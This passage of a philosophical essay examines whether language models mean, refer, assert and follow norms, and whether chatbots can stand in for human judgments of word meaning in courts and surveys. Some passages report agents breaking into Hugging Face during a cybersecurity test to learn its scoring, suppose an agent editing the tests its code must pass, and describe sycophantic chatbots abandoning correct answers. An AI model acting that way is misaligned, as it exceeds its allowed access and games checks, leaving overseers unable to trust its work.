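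A model's training text has the same history. People wrote it about things, so its strings aren't bare shapes like the ants' trails. This is a good answer to the argument that a model has only form to work with, as the octopus on the telegraph cable supposedly did. But the model's own use of "Peano" can refer in the way Luke's does only if the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen call whether it belongs the central question and leave it open.

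Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that Luke, despite his ignorance, still intends to refer to someone. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but think it could be as slight as that of a small child who uses names as others do without any idea of reference or speech communities. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and whose only contact with the world is a screen controlled by his brainwaves. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept Izzy as a member of their speech community, so isolation from the world doesn't seem to be what excludes language models from one. But Izzy wants to get out, so we would wrong him if we promised to open the door and didn't. It is much less clear that anyone could wrong a chatbot in this way.

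Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever agree that a chatbot's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means what it usually means. But they think philosophers built their theories of meaning around human beings and have to rebuild them to explain this. Mandelkern and Linzen think the existing theories may already explain it, and Stone and Stojnić are sure that a suitable one does. If they are right, it takes little for a chatbot's words to have meaning, so the fact that they do tells us little about the chatbot.

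In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald take a position between the camps. They begin by defending the view that models are like libraries, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions of their own. A printed copy of a sentence has derivative meaning, because it gets its meaning from the author's original. A program that picked single words by their frequency could output words with derivative meaning, but not sentences, because the way it combined the words would not derive from anything people had written. Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model, however, can produce whole new passages whose meaning derives from human writing.

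New names are harder to explain if a language model is like a library. Suppose a coding agent writes a small program, calls it "tidy_dates", and uses that name in its instructions to other agents. No human ever used the name for that program, so the agent can't have inherited the name's reference from anyone. A librarian could decide what to call something. If we say the agent did too, we credit it with an intention. But we don't have to draw that conclusion. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, Lederman and Mahowald hold that models' words can refer because models are sensitive to whether their training text was intelligible, even though models don't belong to our speech communities.

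### Whether a program can promise

A sentence in a library book can be true, but a promise needs someone to make it. Promising, warning and ordering are speech acts, things people do by saying something. Reto Gubelmann argued that language has no symbol grounding problem if meaning is a matter of norms, but he denies that language models are speakers. He reasons that speaking is a way of acting, that acting requires intentions, and that models have none.

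Gubelmann tests for intention by asking whether we can distinguish a malfunction from a deliberate wrong. A police officer may misread a number plate, or she may write down the wrong number on purpose. But he thinks that if a chatbot gives hopeless advice about hunting deer, it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot meant to protect the deer. Like a watch, it functions or malfunctions by standards that people set for it. Even a bacterium differs from a watch in this respect, because it keeps itself alive and so has at least one goal of its own.

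That test looked more decisive when chatbots only answered questions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. The investigators clearly thought it made sense to ask what the agents were after. Enzo Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, replies in *Asymmetric Communication* that the agents had no goal of their own and pursued the one people had given them by a route nobody had specified. He calls this "unsupervised execution, not autonomy".

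This reply is weaker than it seems, because employees also pursue goals that others set, often in ways nobody specified, and they are still acting. Gubelmann could say that people, unlike AI agents, also have more basic goals of their own, starting with staying alive. People do have such goals, but it isn't obvious why something must care about its own survival before it can tell someone the time.

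Stone and Stojnić have a better reason for doubt. To intend to communicate, a speaker must be trying to get some particular thing across. But preference training rewards pieces of text, whatever they convey. A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's the left one" to a user who thinks so, and "Yes, it's the right one" to a user who thinks the opposite. It pleases both, but it isn't trying to tell either of them anything about left or right. This argument depends on what developers reward, so it is weaker where they reward true answers or working code.

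*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches Gubelmann's conclusion from a different premise, that models can't learn or understand causal relations. It argues that models therefore can't understand other minds, because understanding a mind means having a causal theory of it. The premise about causal relations is doubtful for agents that can run experiments. An agent that changes one line of a program, runs it, and sees whether the error disappears is learning about causes in much the way people do.

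### Keeping score

The debate about intentions concerns what goes on inside a speaker. Brandom, who argued that a norm can't be just a regularity, looks instead at how speakers treat one another. In his account, people in a conversation keep score by tracking what the others have committed themselves to, what follows from those commitments, and whether the others are entitled to them.

Suppose Rosa has baked a cake, and Ben asks whether his brother, who is allergic to nuts, can eat it. Rosa says that there are no nuts in it. Ben can now rely on her word and pass it on, and if his brother challenges him, he can refer him to Rosa. Then Ben asks whether the icing is marzipan. Rosa says it is, not knowing that marzipan consists largely of ground almonds. Ben's score for Rosa changes as follows:

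| What Rosa does | What Ben holds her committed to | Is she entitled to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says there are no nuts in the cake | No nuts, and therefore no almonds | Yes, since she baked it |
| Says the icing is marzipan | No nuts, but also almonds | No, because the two conflict |
| Learns what marzipan is and takes back her first claim | Almonds | Yes |

Rosa was committed to the claim that the cake contained almonds before she knew it, so her commitments depend on more than what she had in mind. When she takes back her claim, Ben also loses his right to tell his brother that the cake is safe. Rosa keeps score of Ben's commitments too. If he now said that his brother had no allergies, she would want to know why he had asked.

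Suppose Ben had sent the recipe to a chatbot instead. The conversation could have gone the same way, word for word. Fenoglio still thinks that only Ben would have been keeping score. In his view, talk between people and models is "asymmetric communication", which meets three conditions however capable the model is:

1. Only the human side enforces standards of correctness.
2. Only humans bear commitments and answer for the consequences.
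3. An output has no standing until a human takes it up, so one that nobody reads has none at all.

Software tests and proof checkers also check whether outputs are correct, as humans do, and a chatbot can point out that Ben has contradicted himself. Fenoglio can rightly answer that the standards come from human practices, but Ben didn't invent the standards he applies to Rosa either.

The need for uptake doesn't separate people from machines. Fenoglio takes the idea from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication is complete only when a receiver interprets it. By that standard, a letter from Rosa that nobody opens doesn't communicate anything either. To separate the two, Fenoglio has to add that uptake by a machine doesn't count. He does say that an exchange between programs has no communicative standing if no human ever reads it, but he can't use this as a reason because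 it is the conclusion he needs to establish.

The condition about commitments is much stronger. If Ben's brother ends up in hospital, Rosa will have to face them both, which nobody expects of a chatbot, and Ben may never trust her baking again.

Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario (2025), in *The bewitching AI*, go further than Fenoglio and argue that communication with a model is an illusion. They say that communication requires people to hold certain reference points constant, and that models can't keep track of negations and contradictions through a whole dialogue. They think people don't notice because they follow familiar language-games blindly and assume they have been understood until something goes wrong. Fenoglio agrees that models can't hold these reference points constant, but replies that people can do it for both sides.

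The claim about negation looks much weaker now than when it was made. Someone who proves a theorem by contradiction has to assume that it is false and keep track of that assumption for pages, and in 2026 AI systems have produced many long, correct proofs. Models may still lose track of what was said in ordinary conversation, but the remaining question is how often. Bottazzi Grifoni and Ferrario also say that improvement in handling stereotyped conversations can only deepen the illusion. That is true if there is an illusion, but the improvement can't be evidence that there is one.

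### A position nobody can see in a transcript

Fenoglio says that nothing a model does could show that it has undertaken a commitment, because "the criterion is not behavioral but positional". On this view, to undertake a commitment, a speaker must hold a position in a practice where others can challenge the speaker's claims, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements, and must bear the consequences.

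Fenoglio's thesis is testable, even though this sounds like a way of protecting it from evidence. We would test it by looking at courts, contracts and customs instead of transcripts. Similarly, to find out whether a woman is a judge, we check whether someone appointed her, not how well she reasons about the law. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

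Elsewhere he is less cautious, writing that the asymmetry is not a temporary limitation of the technology and that the rule-following argument shows that no fact about an isolated system determines its normative status. But if that argument works, it applies equally to an isolated person. And a chatbot that millions of people question and correct isn't isolated. If the asymmetry depends on position, it will last only as long as people refuse to give machines that position.

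Behaviour also matters more than Fenoglio allows. In 1386 a court in Falaise tried a sow for killing a child and sentenced her to death. The court gave her the position of defendant, but she couldn't answer the charge, and no other pig could learn from the verdict. The trial seems absurd to us because pigs can't do these things. So although no behaviour is enough to make something accountable, some abilities are necessary, and behaviour is our evidence for them.

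### Responding to norms and owning them

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2026) distinguishes sensitivity to norms from responsibility under them. A system is sensitive to norms if it tracks them and adjusts its behaviour after breaking them. It is responsible under norms only if it recognises that it is bound by them and accepts what it says as its own. Leighton thinks that models are sensitive but not responsible, and that they therefore take part in linguistic practice without being full agents.

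In Leighton's example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. The user says he meant Paris, Texas. The model apologises and mentions that town's replica of the Eiffel Tower, which wears a cowboy hat. This clears up the misunderstanding and gives the user what he wanted. Leighton thinks this kind of repair is enough for the model to contribute to the practice. The ability comes largely from post-training, because human raters preferred responses that admitted and corrected errors.

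However, Stone and Stojnić cite research from 2024 in which chatbots often withdrew correct answers when users challenged them. If Rosa had taken back whatever she said each time Ben frowned, he would soon have stopped asking her. A challenged speaker should withdraw a claim only if the objection is good, so a model that gives way to every challenge is sensitive to disapproval more than to norms. We can test this by raising good and bad objections to a model's correct answers and seeing whether it distinguishes between them.

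To show that models don't take responsibility for what they say, Leighton points out that a model may apologise for naming Sydney as the capital of Australia and then make the same mistake in a new conversation. This is mainly evidence of poor memory. Leighton considers models with longer memories too, but argues that retrieving an earlier statement isn't the same as being committed to it. A model may reason its way to one answer today and the opposite tomorrow without trying to reconcile them, whereas a responsible person would have to defend one, drop one, or explain why the cases differ.

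Researchers could check whether agents with lasting memories ever do this unprompted. Leighton might still say that such an agent had only learned to act as if it were responsible, since ownership is supposed to require self-awareness. The distinction between sensitivity and responsibility may well be conceptual, as Leighton says, but whether a particular system is responsible or only sensitive is partly an empirical question. According to Fenoglio, Marie Theresa O'Connor reached a similar view in 2025. She asked whether AI systems could be fellow participants in language-games and concluded that behavioural evidence alone can't settle the question.

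The way children learn to promise suggests that participation in a practice comes in degrees. Parents say "But you promised!" to a three-year-old who has only a hazy idea of what she did. They treat her as slightly more responsible than she is, and this is part of how she becomes responsible. A chatbot can do some things she can't, such as explaining when a promise lapses, but nobody is raising it to take responsibility for its own promises.

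If a chatbot makes assertions and can't answer for them, someone else may have to. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that treating the chatbot as a proxy for its makers doesn't solve the problem, because the responsibility that comes with a speech act is owed by one party to another. He thinks this responsibility fits the chatbot itself best. So either chatbots don't really speak, or we need a broader notion of responsibility.

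In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. This fits Fenoglio's claim that accountability stays with humans, but supports it less than it seems to, because airlines often have to pay for their employees' mistakes too, and nobody infers that the employees weren't talking to the passengers. The two cases differ in what happens afterwards, since a manager can reprimand an employee, who may apologise, argue or resign, whereas engineers simply change the chatbot.

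Chatbots also commonly come with a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important answers. Someone who added this to everything she said would hardly be vouching for any of it. Much of what chatbots output may therefore lie somewhere between an assertion and a search result.

### Habits among machines

Every conversation discussed so far has included a human. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had language models play a naming game with each other. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, and they scored if the names matched. The agents remembered their own recent rounds but couldn't see what the rest of the population was doing. Even so, whole populations settled on a single name. Sometimes a population favoured a particular name even though the agents showed no such preference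 individually. A small group that stuck to a different name could also get the others to adopt it.

David Lewis would probably have called the result a convention. Each agent does best by picking the name the others pick, and a different name would have worked just as well, much as it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on as long as they agree.

The models could have learned how to coordinate from human text. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, avoided this possibility by starting with two simple agents that had no language. Each agent could see only its own state but needed to know the other's, and they could exchange only a few kinds of signal. They developed a code for telling each other their states. The environment also echoed their signals back, so they learned to detect when an echo didn't match what they had tried to send. Machines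 can therefore form conventions, and detect one kind of error, without learning from human text.

It is less clear that such conventions are norms. In the naming game, two agents that pick different names both lose, and nothing marks either one as mistaken. Fenoglio argues that these patterns become norms only when humans use them to oversee or evaluate the agents. He has a point about the naming game, because the researchers chose to reward matching names. But Wittgenstein's spectator told mistakes from legal moves by the players' behavior, and that test doesn't require the players to be human. If agents corrected those that broke the convention, accepted each other's corrections, and did both even when they lost points by doing so, a spectator would have the same grounds for seeing a norm as he has with people.

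Behaviour could also spread among agents by imitation alone. Suppose one agent in a team cheats on its task, for example by editing the test its code has to pass, and its teammates then start to cheat too. An observer would see the shared behaviour but couldn't yet tell whether the agents had learned a rule of the group or only a trick.

To find out, he could watch what happens when the team rejects the first agent's cheat. If the other agents were learning what their group allowed, they should then cheat much less. If they cheated almost as often, they would have learned from the example that cheating was possible, and learned little from the rejection. People sometimes learn this way too. A sign saying that many visitors steal fossils can give other visitors the idea. But a group whose members copied one another's mistakes and ignored the corrections would have shared habits and hardly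 any norms.

### Correction and consequences

Fenoglio thinks post-training doesn't draw models into human practices, even though people correct them during it. He says it only shapes their outputs to suit human preferences, and that a model can't take in the reasons behind those preferences because "there is nowhere inside the system for reasons to reside". This argument is odd given his view that standing depends on position, not on what is inside. His claim about the inside is also doubtful, because Kwon's experiments found that models represent whether a person wants praise or criticism, which is the kind of thing that makes one reply better than another.

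A simpler difference between post-training and Ben's correction of Rosa is that Rosa can object. When he tells her about the almonds, she can ask whether he is sure or say that she used a substitute, and he may turn out to be wrong. A rater's preference for one response over another changes the model without giving it a chance to reply. In conversation, though, a chatbot can tell Ben that its recipe uses apricot kernels, and he may withdraw his objection. Each side corrects the other in that exchange, although the chatbot may not remember it later.

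Agents that act in the world weaken another objection, that a model's words do nothing until a person uses them. When an agent deletes a file or sends an order to a supplier, its words have a practical effect without a person first using them. If it tells a second agent to fetch some data and the wrong data arrives, it can send the second agent back, as the builder does when his assistant brings a beam by mistake. Fenoglio replies that people chose the project and can shut it down. The same is true of most building sites, where the assistant is certainly taking part in the language-game.

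But the assistant can also be owed wages and get into trouble for dropping a slab. A firm could try to give an agent something similar by letting one agent keep a permanent name, publishing a record of the promises made under that name, and setting aside a deposit to compensate anyone the agent lets down. Customers could then challenge the agent, claim from the deposit, and stop dealing with it. That would meet much of Fenoglio's description of a position in a practice. Companies already make contracts and pay damages without having feelings, although people run them.

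A critic might object that losing the deposit wouldn't matter to the agent. Training could make the agent behave as if it mattered, by rewarding it for protecting the money. But whether the loss would be bad for the agent itself is closer to Wittgenstein's other question, whether a machine could be in pain, and the agent's skill with words doesn't seem to answer that.

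## When can a statistical summary stand in for people who take part?

People rely on dictionaries, maps and price indices, even though these can't be held responsible for their contents. In 2024 an American judge suggested that courts might rely on chatbots too. The case involved James Snell, a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline for a family. After a girl hurt herself on it, the family sued him, and his insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word.

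In a separate opinion in the Eleventh Circuit's *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom described trying to work out whether installing a trampoline fits the ordinary meaning of "landscaping." Dictionaries didn't help him much. A definition limited to natural features would exclude garden paths and lights, and one limited to improving a yard's looks would exclude regrading it to keep the basement dry, which Newsom had done and thought of as landscaping. Looking at photographs of the trampoline, he felt that it wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why. On a whim, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT, which answered that installing a trampoline can be part of landscaping. Newsom proposed that judges consider using chatbots alongside dictionaries.

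### Four jobs

Whether that is a good idea depends on what the chatbot is supposed to do. It could:

1. describe how people use the word "landscaping";
2. predict what people would say about Snell's trampoline;
3. advise a contractor who is buying insurance;
4. decide whether the policy covers the trampoline.

A good description needs a fair sample of what people say and some judgment about which differences matter. Newsom explains that Merriam-Webster's editors spend a couple of hours a day reading published material and marking examples for a database of more than 70 million words. A definer then goes through the examples and decides how to word the entry. None of them needs to run a landscaping business to define "landscaping". They can also leave hard cases open, which someone predicting an answer about Snell's trampoline can't do. But a prediction needs no reasons, because it only has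 to match what people would say.

Good advice depends on what a mistake would cost as well as on a correct prediction. Suppose 70% of people would count a trampoline as landscaping, and this gives the contractor a 70% chance of being covered. If he faces a one in 200 chance each year of a $300,000 claim, the 30% chance that he isn't covered costs him $450 a year on average, so he should pay $300 for extra cover. It would be better still to ask the insurer in writing whether his policy covers trampolines.

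A good adviser would also have asked what Snell wrote on his application form, because the court based its decision on it. He had said that his work didn't include putting up recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. The court ruled against him without settling what "landscaping" means. Even a good summary of how people use the word wouldn't have revealed what he wrote on the form.

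A statistical summary can predict a decision, but making one requires authority. A lawyer can help a client by predicting how a judge will rule, but the judge can't reach her ruling by predicting it. She has to weigh reasons, and the losing side can appeal. A summary can still decide a question if the participants agree to abide by it. Scrabble tournament players agree to abide by a word list, and a word on the list is valid even if no player has ever seen it outside the game. An insurer and a contractor could likewise agree to use a particular chatbot's answer to settle what "landscaping" covers. That answer would then be correct for the purposes of their agreement, even if it summarised ordinary use badly.

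### Prices, censuses and chatbots

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that we should compare large models with print, markets and bureaucracies instead of thinking of them as intelligent agents. In an example they take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, a tin mine floods, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though most of them never hear about the flood. The price summarises what many people know and want. Government statistics similarly summarise a population. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, meaning that they leave things out and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is likewise dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, and with the people who rated the model's answers.

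This comparison explains how a summary can help people who know little of what went into it, and how relying on it can harm them. Before the 2008 crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market. Farrell and colleagues expect large models to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare or new ones.

Farrell and colleagues' claim that models aren't agents is harder to defend now that AI systems carry on engineering work for days. But their comparison of models with social institutions doesn't depend on that claim, since a company can both act and summarise. A bigger problem is that their examples have different functions. Gross domestic product describes an economy, while an election result decides who governs because a constitution gives it that authority. Buyers and sellers also correct a price by trading. If tin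 is too expensive, manufacturers buy less and the price falls. If a chatbot is wrong about "landscaping", the contractor loses money, but the model doesn't change unless its developers find out and retrain it. Farrell and colleagues do point out that societies built other institutions to control earlier technologies, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

### A model of what?

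When the aim is to describe and predict, we could judge a language model as we judge models in science. Ladyman and Nefdt, in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, argue that a scientific model doesn't have to show how something works. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system could still predict where the planets would appear. Kepler's model also implied that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon, because it put Venus inside the Earth's orbit around the Sun. But it didn't include the forces that move the planets. Ladyman and Nefdt say that successful models capture "modal structure", which includes patterns in what would or could happen as well as what did.

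Ladyman and Nefdt think language models are good models of the corpora they train on, because they predict similar text well. They consider language models decent models of language learning, since these show what a learner can pick up without a built-in grammar, though from far more language than any child hears. They are also cautiously optimistic that language models capture some of the structure of language itself, partly because the models succeed at matching verbs to their subjects even when other nouns come between them. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system.

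This is a convincing case that models can describe and predict, but the comparison with astronomy fails for deciding what is correct. When astronomers found that Mercury strayed slightly from the orbit Newton's theory predicted, the theory was wrong. When a pupil writes "could of", the teacher concludes that the pupil is wrong. A scientific model has to be revised when people depart from it, but a standard doesn't. If a chatbot and ordinary speakers disagree about trampolines, the chatbot is wrong as a model of what they say, but if they have all agreed to go by the chatbot, the speakers are wrong.

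A scientific model also needs a definite target. Trott's *What "language" is a language model a model of?* discusses a 2024 paper in which Jack Grieve and nine colleagues argue that every corpus represents a particular variety of language. Varieties differ by dialect (who is speaking), register (in what situation) and period. A model trained only on American text is more likely to misinterpret a British driver who talks about putting something in the "boot", and adding more American text won't fix this.

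Newsom thought that chatbots' training data reflect how ordinary people talk, because they range from novels to gossip and comment threads. He admitted that they leave out talk that never gets online, but he saw little reason to worry that people choose their words in a way that skews the data. The word "landscaping" doesn't support his view well. Contractors who advertise online have a reason to use it broadly, since it brings in customers, while conversations between neighbours go unrecorded.

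### Asking a model instead of a hundred people

Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful way to settle ordinary meaning would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could replace such a poll. It used 138 invented insurance disputes, each judged by about 30 people. GPT-4 did best of the 15 models. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought a loss was covered. With a cut-off the researchers chose using the human answers, it picked the majority's verdict 83% of the time. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

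In one dispute, a sculptor's bathtub cracked and paint leaked through her floor. Her policy covered damage caused by a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4's output strongly supported paying her, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

The researchers also asked each question in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". Out of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict every time. Some of the wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that John is not covered, would confuse people too, and the researchers didn't test all nine on people. Most of the models were small, and the researchers deliberately chose ones with little post-training, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots in 2026.

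Their explanation matters more for Newsom's proposal. They suggest that a chatbot asked about a word's meaning relies more on what people say about the word, as in dictionaries and forum discussions, than on how they use it. Newsom's own query fits this explanation. ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering "the visible features of an area of land", and Snell's lawyers had already quoted Wikipedia, which defined it as any activity that modifies "the visible features of an area of land". Newsom took ChatGPT's answer as evidence of how ordinary people talk, but it may have mostly repeated how reference works define the word.

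### Digital twins

Predicting one person's answer is harder than predicting a majority's. To build a "digital twin", researchers give a model many of a person's answers and ask it how that person would answer a new question. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) introduced a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each answered more than 500 questions. In the first tests, the twins matched people's answers about 88% as accurately as people matched their own earlier answers.

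In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, and 1,784 took part. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with one person's earlier answers in its prompt. Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so an answer one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

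| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given the 500 answers were slightly better at ranking people than twins given 14 facts such as age, income and political party, but hardly any more accurate. The twins also varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Even their averages were often wrong. They missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, about the error expected from asking only ten people.

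People are hard to predict, though. Peng and colleagues gave a conventional statistical model the same 500 answers, along with up to 650 other people's answers to the new question, and its correlation still stayed below 0.29. Without any of those other people's answers, the twins did as well as the statistical model did with about 180 of them, which could save a researcher some time when planning a study. Replacing GPT-4.1 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the results overall.

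Some of the errors suggest that the twins relied more on published research than on the person. People tend to stay with a preselected option, and the twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one. They also tended to get factual questions right when the people they were imitating didn't.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, asked how many human respondents such twins could replace. They looked at 12 older experiments, including one on framing, in which different descriptions of the same options lead people to choose differently. The framing effect was fairly similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94). But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' answers were almost no help in predicting how individuals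 would answer. The twins were best at telling individuals apart in another experiment, with a correlation of 0.26, but their average effect in that experiment went in the wrong direction.

A study's precision depends on that correlation, written ρ. If researchers have n human respondents and as many extra twins as they like, the twins can at best make the study as precise as one with

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

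respondents. With ρ = 0.26, a study of 1,000 people becomes as good as one of about 1,072. With ρ = 0.003, the twins don't add even one person. Wang and colleagues also simulated studies that had recruited only about 90% of the people they needed. At the experiments' original sizes, the twins never made up the missing 10%. In smaller studies that needed only 128 people, they did so in 18% of the simulations for one experiment, and in 3% or fewer for each of the others.

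Newer models improved more at estimating averages than at predicting individuals. Democrats and Republicans overestimate how badly the other party thinks of them by 24 to 38 points on four measures. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of these gaps were off by 45 points on average and GPT-5.4's by 23, but the average correlation for individuals rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. Correcting GPT-5.4's estimates with answers from 500 people brought them within 4 points of the human results. A model can therefore help estimate an average if researchers also survey enough people to correct its estimates, but those corrections can't supply missing information about individuals.

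Losing the variation also matters in court. American courts generally read ambiguous insurance wording in the policyholder's favour. Suppose 55% of people think a trampoline isn't landscaping and 45% think it is. That split is good evidence that "landscaping" is ambiguous, which would help someone in Snell's position. If nearly all of a model's simulated respondents gave the majority's answer, the word would look clear and he would lose.

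### When the practice moves

Language models go out of date, as dictionaries do. A model can look up recent events on the web, but what it learned in training stays fixed until its developers update it. Unlike Kepler's model, which had no effect on the planets, a language model can also change the practice it summarises, because hundreds of millions of people read what chatbots write.

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", much more than people did. These words soon became common in scientific papers, but that could be because scientists pasted in ChatGPT's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, therefore looked at unscripted speech. The latest version of their study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. They estimated how often people would have said "delve"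 without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed the same trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than estimated.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight less common, though the evidence was strong for only 13 of the rises and two of the falls. The researchers repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no similar change.

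In one experiment, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for an object, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, people described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. This shows that chatbots can influence how people speak, at least for a few minutes. People pick up words from each other in much the same way.

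Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller and less consistent effect in 22 million words of podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common and six less common, while their synonyms rose and fell about equally often. The overall rise was statistically significant, but most of the changes in single words, including "delve", weren't.

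*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports that words associated with AI writing have also become more common in news writing, though journalists may have used AI to write some of it. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined 2.5 million papers and found that only slightly more than a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in them were affected. This count understates the change, because most of those distinct words are probably names, symbols and misspellings that hardly anyone uses. The affected words' share of running text would be a better measure.

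The rise of "delve" didn't last. By early 2026, people used it about 15% less on science and technology podcasts, and 30% less on business podcasts, than they were estimated to have done without ChatGPT. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that, in writing too, some words became rarer once people recognised them as signs of AI, while others, such as "significant", kept spreading. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers avoid "delve" because they don't want to sound like a chatbot. OpenAI's later models also use it less.

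If that is right, both the word's frequency and its use, in Wittgenstein's sense, changed. A scientist who wrote "delve" in 2021 sounded slightly formal, but by 2025 she risked looking as if she hadn't written the paper herself. A model trained on text from 2021 could correctly describe how people had used the word and still give her bad advice about using it in 2025.

The influence can also make a model look more accurate than it was. If contractors, insurers and homeowners keep asking chatbots what counts as landscaping, most people may eventually say that it includes trampolines. ChatGPT's answer to Newsom would then match ordinary use, partly because chatbots had spread it. To test what a model learned from people, researchers would need judgments that people made before they started asking chatbots.
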